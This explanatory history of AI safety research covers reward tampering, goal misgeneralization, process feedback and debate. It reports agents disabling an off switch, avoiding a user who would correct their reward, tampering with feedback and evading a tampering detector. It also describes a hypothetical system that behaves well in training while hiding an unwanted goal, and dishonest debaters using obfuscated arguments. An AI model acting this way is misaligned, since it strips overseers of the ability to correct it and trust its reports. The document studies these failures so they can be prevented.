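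Under the new reward, the system gains nothing by changing opinions, but its choices can still change them. Suppose a third feed, of celebrity gossip, would get 5 clicks from the calm user and also leave them more cynical. The system would choose that feed because 5 is the highest prediction, and the cynicism would be a side effect with no influence on the choice. A designer who thinks the cynicism is harmful would have to deal with it some other way.

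The fix also depends on the prediction model's training data. If the data came from users who had spent a week with an outrage feed, the model could learn that such feeds get 7 clicks without learning that anger is the reason. It would then predict 7 for the calm user, and the system would show outrage again. The designer could still draw the same diagram, with no arrow from the new opinions to the reward, but the predicted clicks would include the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that treats each post as independent of the others, or one trained on data in which each user saw a single post. They warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

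### Cutting the path at either end

The recommender's new reward cuts the path after the variable. A designer could also cut it before the variable, so that the agent can't influence the variable at all. Everitt and colleagues showed both cuts in 2019 with a system that earns reward for answering questions correctly. Such a system can affect the world through its answers, though researchers had hoped it would be safer than an agent that acts in the world. If people trust its prediction that a company will go bankrupt, investors may pull out and cause the bankruptcy, which makes the answer correct. A path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system could earn more by making self-fulfilling predictions.

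In 2017, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed a fix called a counterfactual oracle. After asking each question, the operators flip a weighted coin. If it comes up heads, they read the answer and give no reward. If it comes up tails, nobody reads the answer, and once the truth is known, a machine gives the system a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The answer can affect the world only when there is no reward, so no single question has a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward. The drawbacks are that people never see the answers the system is rewarded for, and that training works only if enough answers go unread.

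Response incentives led the researchers to questions of fairness. Consider a program that estimates drivers' accident risk from their address and marital status. In the toy model of Carey and colleagues, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded, though not how many happen. Age affects real accidents, and marital status affects nothing. One definition calls a decision about a person *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had they differed in some characteristic, such as race. The researchers proved that an optimal program can be fair in this sense exactly when it has no response incentive on that characteristic. The program can't respond to age because it can't detect it. It does receive marital status, but an optimal program can ignore it. Of the three, only race can have a response incentive, because it affects the address the program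 receives.

The result for race is different under the 2019 concept. Once the program has the address, adding race would not improve its predictions of recorded accidents, so race has no value of information. Carey and colleagues therefore suggest that designers could worry only about characteristics that pass both tests, and in this model none does. Whether that is right depends on whether it is acceptable to charge people more for their address when race helped to determine it, a moral question that the diagram can't settle.

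### What the diagrams cannot do

The four tests give only yes-or-no answers. The recommender's diagram would be the same even if angry users clicked only one extra post in a million. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their criteria can therefore overestimate incentives. They cited Christopher Meek's 1995 proof that when a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, they do so under almost every choice of probabilities, and thought a similar result probably holds for incentives. Such a result would make it rare for an incentive the diagram allows to be exactly zero, but the incentive could still be too small for training to find.

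A positive answer doesn't mean that the behaviour is harmful, either. If an angry user in the recommender example clicked only 3 outrage posts instead of 7, the system would do best with the mixed feed, which would get 4 clicks. If the user shown the mixed feed were as angry as the outrage feed would have made them, it would get only 2. By the definition, the system still has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, but it now gains by keeping the user calm.

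The method also depends on somebody knowing the diagram, and the researchers had no systematic way of drawing one. They point out that people often know roughly what affects what, even when they can't put numbers on it, and that checking a diagram is quick enough to repeat for several versions. Checking several versions helps when designers disagree about an arrow, but not when nobody has thought of the arrow, which was the case for many of the surprises in Krakovna's list. The researchers who made the walking robot, for example, could not have drawn an arrow for a bug in the simulated physics that they didn't know about.

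Causal diagrams are awkward when an earlier event decides which arrows exist. The counterfactual oracle needed two diagrams, one for heads and one for tails, and a system with many such forks would need many more. Decision trees, which give every possible sequence of events its own branch, handle this better, but they grow quickly.

The theory also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational. Everitt and colleagues call this almost always unrealistic, but defend it because systems should come closer to rational behaviour as they become more intelligent. The off-switch world from 2017 shows why the assumption needs care. A diagram of that world alone would allow an incentive to disable the switch and would predict the same behaviour from A2C and Rainbow, but only A2C disabled it. Everitt and colleagues note that different training algorithms can correspond to different diagrams, so to draw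 the right one, a designer has to know what the algorithm optimises as well as the rules of the game. An agent's behaviour may also depend on its beliefs about the world, which the basic diagrams leave out.

All four criteria in this form apply to a single decision by a single agent, but most RL involves many decisions. A researcher can treat a whole policy as one decision, as with the vacuum cleaner, but then can't tell which of its actions has the incentive. The researcher can instead study one decision and assume the others stay the same, but that assumption can fail when there are several agents, because they adapt to one another. A card player who learns that you can see their hand will play differently, and the extra information may leave you worse off.

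Everitt and colleagues found that this matters for actor-critic RL, a common kind of RL that includes A2C. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's score. If the critic stays fixed, nothing the action does to the world can change that score, so no path runs from the action through the world to the actor's utility, and the criterion finds no instrumental control incentive on the world. But the critic keeps learning which actions lead to rewarding states, and the actor then behaves as if it were trying to bring those states about. The researchers later found a complete test for value of information when one agent makes several decisions and remembers enough of its past, but they left general definitions for many decisions and many agents to future work.

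## 2019–2022: training objectives designed to remove bad incentives

The recommender that earns reward only for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions is one example of a general method. The designer looks for a path that runs from the agent's decision to its reward through something the agent should not influence, then changes the training objective to remove that path. Between 2019 and 2022, DeepMind researchers applied this method to agents that could rewrite their own reward, to agents that could corrupt the feedback they learn from, and to things like a person's political beliefs, for which nobody can write a good reward. They also began training neural networks to test whether the method worked.

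### Changing the reward function, or what it sees

In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. This differs from gaming the reward, as a vacuum cleaner does when it tips out its dust and collects it again, because gaming leaves the process working as the designer built it. An RL agent's reward usually comes from a program, the implemented reward function, which takes in information about the world and returns a number. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguished two forms of tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes this program or the feedback that people use to correct it. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program intact but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that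 it has arrived.

The researchers worked out remedies in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

where a and b are each either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so a should be +1 and b should be −1, but the program starts with the two the wrong way round. A user on one square sets both numbers correctly when the agent passes. Two other squares stand for the program's own memory, and stepping on them flips the sign of a or b.

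An ordinary RL agent earns the most reward by getting both numbers to +1 and then collecting everything. The harmful path runs from the agent's action to the reward function, and from there to every later reward.

### Scoring plans with the present reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a remedy in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let S₂ be the state at step 2 and Θ₂ the reward function in force at that step, so that R(S₂; Θ₂) is the reward the agent then receives. At step 1, an ordinary agent maximises

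R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

Under Schmidhuber's remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization, the agent maximises

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

The agent simulates the outcome of each plan and scores every simulated state with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by flipping a, because Θ₁ still deducts a point for each diamond.

This removes the direct path but leaves a longer one, from the agent's action to the reward function, then to its next action, and on to the states that Θ₁ scores. The agent will score its plans at step 2 with Θ₂, so if the user has corrected the function by then, it will start pushing rocks back out of the goal area. That would lower its score under Θ₁, so an agent that anticipates this at step 1 has an incentive to avoid the user. In the grid world, this agent no longer uses the switches to rewrite its reward function, but it walks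 around the user as it collects rocks, which keeps the wrong reward function from being corrected.

To cut the longer path, the designer makes the agent plan as if it would go on using Θ₁ for the rest of the task. This agent heads for the rocks by the shortest route, which crosses the user's square. The user corrects the reward, and from then on the agent collects diamonds. Rainbow behaved in much the same way toward the off switch in the 2017 gridworlds, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that algorithms of its family may plan like this naturally. The good outcome depends partly on the layout, because the agent has no incentive to either avoid or find the user. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have gone on collecting rocks. It also wouldn't protect its reward function from accidental damage.

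A different design gives the agent a reason to look for the user. The agent treats the intended reward as a fixed but unknown fact, and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent's actions can't change that fact, so there is no causal path through it to remove. In the grid world, the agent goes to the user at once. But it now gains from any information about the user's wishes, and the researchers point out that it might interrogate the user forcefully to get some. The designer also has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relationship. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may ignore a correct instruction.

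Scoring plans with the present reward function doesn't help against input tampering. In another version of the grid world, the agent and its reward function share a camera, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. The present reward function would count those too. Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy is to give the reward function the agent's estimate of where things are instead of the camera image. The agent needs to keep track of the real diamonds if it has to predict what it will see once the lens is clear. The reward function must be able to read these estimates correctly, and the agent must score its plans with its present way of forming them, or it may gain by changing that method.

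All of these results depend on the researchers' assumptions about which arrows to leave out of the diagram. For example, the researchers assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They note that this could fail if an agent gained by altering its reward function to convince others that it would cooperate. They worked through the grid examples by reasoning and wrote pseudo-code for each design, but trained no agents. They named practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

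### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Several of the same researchers built *REALab*, a simulated 3D world for such experiments (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, but REALab puts the feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes a number, such as the current reward. The agent reads the number from the blocks, and can also change it by pushing or throwing them. The blocks represent any source of feedback that an agent can influence. The researchers give the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which could raise its ratings by getting the user hooked on addictive games.

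The method they tested in this world starts from *approval*, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. This lets training use a horizon of one step, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a chance to tamper later. But the rating arrives after the agent has acted, so an action can still corrupt its own rating by tampering with the feedback mechanism.

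The supervisor could cut this path by rating every action before the agent takes it, but then someone would have to be available at every step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to get a similar effect without making the agent wait for a rating. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, called the *query*. Training adjusts the policy using only the query's rating.

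Suppose there are two actions, working and tampering. The supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, and whenever the agent tampers, the rating it receives goes up by 10, whatever it asked about. These are the ratings it can receive:

| Action carried out | Rating when it asks about working | Rating when it asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

In a simple example, working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the agent is always rated on the action it carried out, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, the agent is rated on an action chosen independently of the one it carried out, so tampering raises the average ratings of both actions equally. If the agent tampers half the time, the average rating is 6 for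 working and 5 for tampering. The gap is 1 however often the agent tampers, so training favours working.

The general proof uses the policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy a little after each rating. Let π(k) be the probability that the policy gives to action k, and ∇log π(k) the direction of adjustment that makes k more likely. The method moves the policy in that direction by an amount proportional to the rating d. Under tampering, d = δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is the supervisor's true rating of the query and c is whatever the executed action added. The average adjustment is therefore proportional to

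E[d ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The last term splits into a product because the agent drew the query independently of the action that caused c. The second factor is always zero because probabilities add up to 1, so the adjustments that make some actions more likely cancel, on average, against those that make others less likely. This leaves the adjustment that uncorrupted ratings would have produced.

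Uesato and colleagues found that the gain from tampering can return even when the query has no effect on the corruption. They also built a version on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is and mostly picks the best. Whenever those estimates favour tampering, the agent becomes more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. Over a whole training run, queries about tampering therefore coincide with inflated ratings without causing them. To correct for this, the researchers made updates larger for queries that the agent rarely asks. In a two-action world like the one above, the corrected version favoured the right action for more than 80% of training in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with ordinary approval. The problem arises from how the policy changes during training, so a diagram of a single step would not have revealed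 it.

### The apple experiment

In the main test, the agent had a limited time to collect apples in REALab. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the run, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. The supervisor was a neural network already trained on the task with true rewards, and it did not specifically penalize tampering. The researchers counted a run as tampering if the number on the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

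| Training method | Runs with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for policy gradients. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12%. An agent with a secure reward channel gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably comes from knocking them accidentally.

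Most of the improvement came from approval with a one-step horizon, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18% without decoupling. Agents trained this way collected apples until their route happened to bring them near a block, then threw it and went back to the apples. Five years later, MONA applied the same combination of one-step optimization and far-sighted approval to language models.

In tests, the detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of runs.

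The evidence for decoupling itself is narrower. In a second task, where the supervisor did penalise tampering, plain approval already cut tampering to 1%, which left little room for decoupling to improve on it. The researchers also generated 1,000 small random worlds that fit the assumptions of their proof. The decoupled agent reached 80% of its supervisor's score in all of them, and the plain approval agent did so in 35%. Each 3D agent trained for about 100 million steps, too many for a human supervisor to rate. The simulated supervisor judged well because it had a secure reward, which the problem setup assumes a real designer lacks.

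The proof also assumes that tampering raises every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions, which they call self-aggrandizing, improve only their own ratings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded by assistants is good. Suppose that tampering in the two-action example added 10 to the rating only when the agent asked about tampering. The average rating for tampering would then be 10 times the share of steps on which the agent tampers, against 1 for working. Training would still push an agent towards work if it tampered less than a tenth of the time, but towards tampering if it tampered more often. The researchers suspect that decoupling can still work while such actions are rare, and it helped in REALab even though REALab doesn't satisfy their assumption.

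### When nobody can say what to reward

Both lines of work assume there is a right reward to protect, which may not be true for some parts of the world. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the state *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. For example, a recommender's designer would struggle to say which political beliefs its users ought to have, and might think it wrong to try. Similarly, the law may forbid a trading agent to move the market price on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues leave the delicate part out of the reward and remove the agent's incentive to control it.

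To do so, they turn the test for an instrumental control incentive into a training objective. Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā some default action. Z(ā) is the value Z would have if the agent had taken ā. The *path-specific objective* for a is

E[U(Z(ā)) | a] − E[U | ā]

The first term is the utility if the agent takes a and everything responds except Z, which develops as it would have under the default. The second term is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect how the actions rank. The calculation therefore excludes any effect that a has on the utility through Z.

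In the paper's small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person stayed where they are, so pushing them does not raise a plan's score, and it takes the long route for 1 point.

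If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to the current delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. They scored the agents with an 11-point penalty for barging that was absent from training. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent averaged 0.9.

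The designer has to choose what "would have happened" to Z. The most principled choice is to simulate a policy the designer trusts and see how Z develops under it. Easier substitutes are a rule of thumb for how Z usually changes, or Z's present value. The earlier designs are special cases. Scoring plans with the present reward function treats the reward function as Z and holds it at its present value. Decoupled approval uses a second, independent draw from the agent's own policy as the default.

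The larger experiment used a simulation by David Krueger and colleagues in which 20 recommenders serve 10 types of user with 10 types of article. Each recommender learns to predict clicks, and every 10 steps the best performers replace the worst. Users who click become more active, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Selection between recommenders therefore favours those that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as acceptable to influence, and selected recommenders by the clicks they would have got if preferences had followed their default course.

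All three kinds of default slowed the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Preferences still drifted, and did so to some extent even when the recommendations were random. The recommender no longer had an incentive to change its users, but it still changed them because an accurate recommender shows people what they already like, and in this simulation that makes them like it more.

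The objective therefore protects the delicate state only if that state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already live with influences from many directions, but they can't show it. In one case they give, stability fails because the articles a user finds most interesting happen to radicalise them, a side effect like the cynicism from the celebrity gossip feed. The earlier tampering designs also rely on stability, though Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody had said so.

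### What the designer has to know

A designer can cut a causal path only after drawing it in a causal diagram. This is easiest for a reward function, which is a program in a known place. It is much harder for a person's beliefs, because the designer must decide which mental states count as delicate, find a way to observe them, and separate them from things the agent may legitimately change, such as loyalty to a good service. Farquhar and colleagues consider the choice of delicate states a complicated ethical decision.

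Even with the right diagram, experiments generally can't measure a path-specific effect that takes more than one step. Suppose that time spent on a website affects both how many articles a user clicks and what they come to believe, and that a default feed would keep them reading for ten minutes. To score a feed that keeps them for an hour, the designer needs to know how much they would click after an hour if they held the beliefs they would have had after ten minutes. No real user is ever in both conditions, and although a simulator can combine them, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator's assumptions. A poor estimate still removes the incentive, provided that the imputed beliefs don't depend on the agent's action in any way. It may, however, make the agent worse at the task, because the agent would be optimising for a hypothetical user rather than a real one.

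The remaining assumption is that a trained system will pursue what its objective rewards. Everitt and colleagues restrict their claims to the objective, and leave aside whether a trained model might end up pursuing something else, as in goal misgeneralization. Uesato and colleagues tried to get closer to the trained system by analysing the learning algorithm step by step instead of assuming that the agent maximises a known utility. This is how they found the problem with Q-learning, but their proofs don't cover how a neural network will behave in situations it did not meet in training. In the MONA paper, which reuses the same diagrams, Farquhar and colleagues write that their method removes the incentive that RL supplies for multi-step reward hacking, but doesn't guarantee that the model won't do it. A model may have learned to do so in another part of its training. That was hardly a concern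 for the apple-collecting agents, which learned only from the feedback under test, but it matters far more for a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing before RL begins.

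## 2022–2024: language models and the first oversight experiments

Different goals can earn the same reward in training but lead to different behavior later. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization* while DeepMind's safety researchers were turning to language models and to the question of how people could judge them.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

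The main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The order changes from run to run, and the agent isn't told what it is. The agent gains reward for each correct sphere, loses some for each wrong one, and can see these rewards as they arrive. In training, a bot that knew the order often walked the route alongside it. The agent learned to follow the bot, and to repeat the route from memory once the bot disappeared.

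The researchers then replaced the partner with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent followed that one too. It avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but collected repeated penalties, scoring far worse than an agent that moved at random. In training, following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order had required the same moves, so the reward, although always correct, did not favour either goal.

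In *goal misgeneralization*, a system in a new situation keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal. In one experiment, the researchers turned an agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They don't count that as goal misgeneralization, because the agent had lost its abilities. It also did less harm, since a stuck agent scores roughly zero, while a competent agent with the wrong goal keeps losing points. The definition concerns only behaviour and doesn't assume that the neural network contains anything like a wish.

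The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten example dialogues in which the computer works out sums such as j + o − 6 by first asking for the two unknown values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the rule "ask for whatever is unknown" and the rule "ask at least one question first".

This limits any safety argument based on incentives. A causal influence diagram covers only the training objective, but the agent's behaviour in new situations also depends on which of the many goals that fit the training data it happened to learn. For example, the recommender that earns reward for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions could learn to show the mixed feed to everybody. It could also learn a policy that shows everybody the mixed feed in training but would switch to outrage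 for a kind of user that training never included. Both policies earn the same reward in training, so nothing in training favours the first.

Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case of this, a hypothetical capable system that has an unwanted goal and understands that its developers would shut it down for misbehaving. During training it would act just like a well-behaved system. They say their real examples reveal little about how likely goal misgeneralization is, because they built many of them to demonstrate it. More varied training can help. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent trained on runs of 25 steps kept gathering shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, and training on runs of 100 steps fixed this. But a designer has to guess beforehand which variety will matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and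 colleagues, still listed goal misgeneralization as one of two general ways in which training for reward could produce an agent with harmful goals, along with a badly specified goal.

### Marking the steps or the answer

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of feedback for language models that write out their reasoning, using a public set of school maths problems. *Outcome-based feedback* judges only the final result, so it can reward a model that reached the right answer through mistakes that cancelled out. *Process-based feedback* judges each step. Two of the lead researchers, Jonathan Uesato and Ramana Kumar, had also led the experiments with REALab.

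The researchers started from a language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. For the outcome-based version, they gave the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They trained it on the solutions with the right final answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers took the most common answer.

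The researchers measured two error rates on problems the models had not seen. The *final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The *trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. The researchers cared most about trace errors because checking the answer cannot catch them. In one case, a model correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days, but wrote along the way that "there are 2 days in a day".

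They also tried using a reward model to pick the best of the 96 solutions, and they trained two versions of it. One learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and the other learned from 1,560 solutions in which raters had marked the first serious mistake.

| Training | How the researchers chose among the 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
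| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on answers alone did almost as well on answers and took far less human effort, since a person has to supply only a number for each problem, but it left many more faulty steps. The trace figures are rough. The 19.8% is an average over two raters. It would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one was enough. The matching range for the imitating model is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap.

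Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on answers agreed with the human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. When they ran RL against this reward model instead of against the answers themselves, the trace error of the model that had never seen human step feedback fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. An assistant may well get better ratings by manipulating its users, so training it on outcomes would not teach it good conduct in the same way.

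Uesato and colleagues also connect step feedback to the earlier work on tampering, and call decoupled approval an especially pure form of step feedback. Maths problems contain nobody to manipulate, so they couldn't be used to test whether step feedback removes the incentive to tamper. MONA later used rewards for single steps to test this.

A drawback of step feedback is that somebody must understand the steps. An AI system can learn to lay out a computer chip from measurements of power use and area, but judging each of its placements would take detailed expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues argue that for step feedback to keep up with outcome-based training in general, people will need help understanding the steps, possibly from other AI systems.

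### What ideal debaters could prove

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one form of such help, called *debate*, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. Suppose one system writes a large change to a program and the other looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function line by line, the critic disputes one call to a software library, and the author cites the library's manual. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check the version in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

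The mathematical case for debate uses the same narrowing. Suppose debater A claims that a computation of a million steps ends in "yes", and the judge can check only one step. A writes down what the computer's memory would contain at the halfway point. If the claim is false, at least one half must contain an error, so debater B names that half, and A writes down the memory at its midpoint. After 20 rounds, one step is left for the judge to check. Each extra round doubles the length of computation the debate can cover.

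The memory has to be small enough to write down, which limits the method to a class of problems called PSPACE. A computer can solve these with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, although doing so may take longer than the age of the universe. With ideal debaters, a judge whose working time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size can settle any problem in the class.

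In the example, B must know which half contains the error. The proof assumes that B is an ideal debater that can work this out, however long it takes, but a real AI system may not be able to.

### Arguments nobody can refute

Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could exploit this assumption. For example, two debaters might argue about whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the two factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that this is false, but to win, the honest one has to say which range contains a factor, and then which tenth of that range, which it can't do.

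An *obfuscated argument* breaks an easy question into parts too hard for either side to settle. If an argument splits into ten parts, each part splits into ten more, and so on for six levels, with only one flaw at the bottom, an opponent who guesses will find it in one debate out of a million. Obfuscation also arose spontaneously in Barnes's experiments, so debaters may drift into it without planning to.

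In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), all then at Google DeepMind, close this loophole by making A write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. B names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest debater can then always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, with little more work than it takes to write or read the argument. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The trick with the ranges fails because the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every number in them, which is impossible for a number of that size.

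People don't always agree about a step, so the researchers also treated human judgement as partly random. In their example, a debater reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out one study as badly designed. The debater must state what share of people would agree with that decision, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, the question goes to human raters, and the debater wins if about three quarters of them agree. Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the number of ratings needed grows with the square of how sensitive the conclusion is to those errors.

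The drawback is that the honest debater must make the full-length argument. The program's author would have to explain every part of the code in advance, instead of only the library call that the critic doubts. In their August 2024 summary of the team's work, Shah and colleagues said this was not quite what they wanted, because an honest debater should need only the time it takes to make an argument that another AI system could follow, which may be far shorter.

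### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the faulty one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down next. She gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she isn't. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice also earns a small reward at the start, in proportion to how likely Bob thinks her answer is to be right.

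Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice can't tell which estimate is badly wrong. She earns almost nothing because most of the subclaims are true, so Bob's estimate for the one she picks is probably off by 0.1, and if she obfuscates again in the next round it will be off by at most 0.01.

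An honest Alice is in a stronger position because she knows that all her subclaims are true. If Bob gives one a low probability, she says it is too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Eventually Bob has to raise his estimate, or the human judge contradicts him. The rewards grow each round, so this one success outweighs all her earlier losses.

Bob can still reject a correct argument by slightly doubting every part of it. If Alice's argument needs all ten subclaims and he gives each a 90% chance, he can reject her conclusion while being only a little wrong about each subclaim. The protocol can't distinguish this from his fair treatment of the obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for honest provers only when their arguments are *stable*. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε (epsilon) probability of being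 overturned, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being overturned.

Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Overturning a random quarter of the favourable studies would leave only half of all studies in favour, so her claim would fail. Each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that are all necessary, overturning one at random makes the conclusion fail, but each step has only a 1/10 chance of being overturned, so ρ is 10.

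With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover can expect to earn at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

while a prover who always lies can expect almost nothing. With five levels, this minimum is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4, and one in a million when ρ is 10. (The largest reward in any round is 1.) A smaller gap means that developers must run more debates before training can tell honest provers from dishonest ones. If the only honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. This makes the method less useful but doesn't let false claims through. The researchers suggest that debaters could hand mathematical proofs, which tend to depend on every step, to a proof-checking program, and save the debate for claims that depend on a mass of uncertain evidence.

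The proof that Bob can compete with Alice also has weaknesses. It says he needs "only slightly more compute" than Alice, but the extra amount includes a factor that grows eightfold with each additional subclaim, from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. This is why the theorem treats the number of subclaims as small and fixed. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, so it establishes that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The guarantee covers his average result over many questions, not each debate. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the researchers later corrected.

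### Weak judges and strong debaters

None of these proofs shows whether debate helps a real, fallible judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weak large language models (LLMs) in place of people and strong ones in place of future superhuman systems. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's strongest model in the experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

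Every question had two possible answers. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. They quoted passages to the judge, and a tool checked that the quotations were real. In five more tasks, on subjects such as maths, logic and science, the debaters and the judge had the same information and differed only in ability. The last task added images. With 128 questions per task and many variations, the study took about 5 million model calls.

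The researchers compared several ways of reaching a verdict:

- *Direct answering*: the judge decides alone. In the article tasks, the researchers ran this both with and without the article.
- *Consultancy*: a single strong model argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it, wrong half of the time, and the judge asks it questions.
- *Debate*: two strong models argue for opposite answers, for three rounds in the standard version.
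- *Open consultancy* and *open debate*: the strong model argues for the answer it would choose itself. In open debate, an opponent argues for the other.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the statistical evidence for this was weakest on the image questions. But consultancy is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the same caveat when it reports debate's advantage over consultancy.

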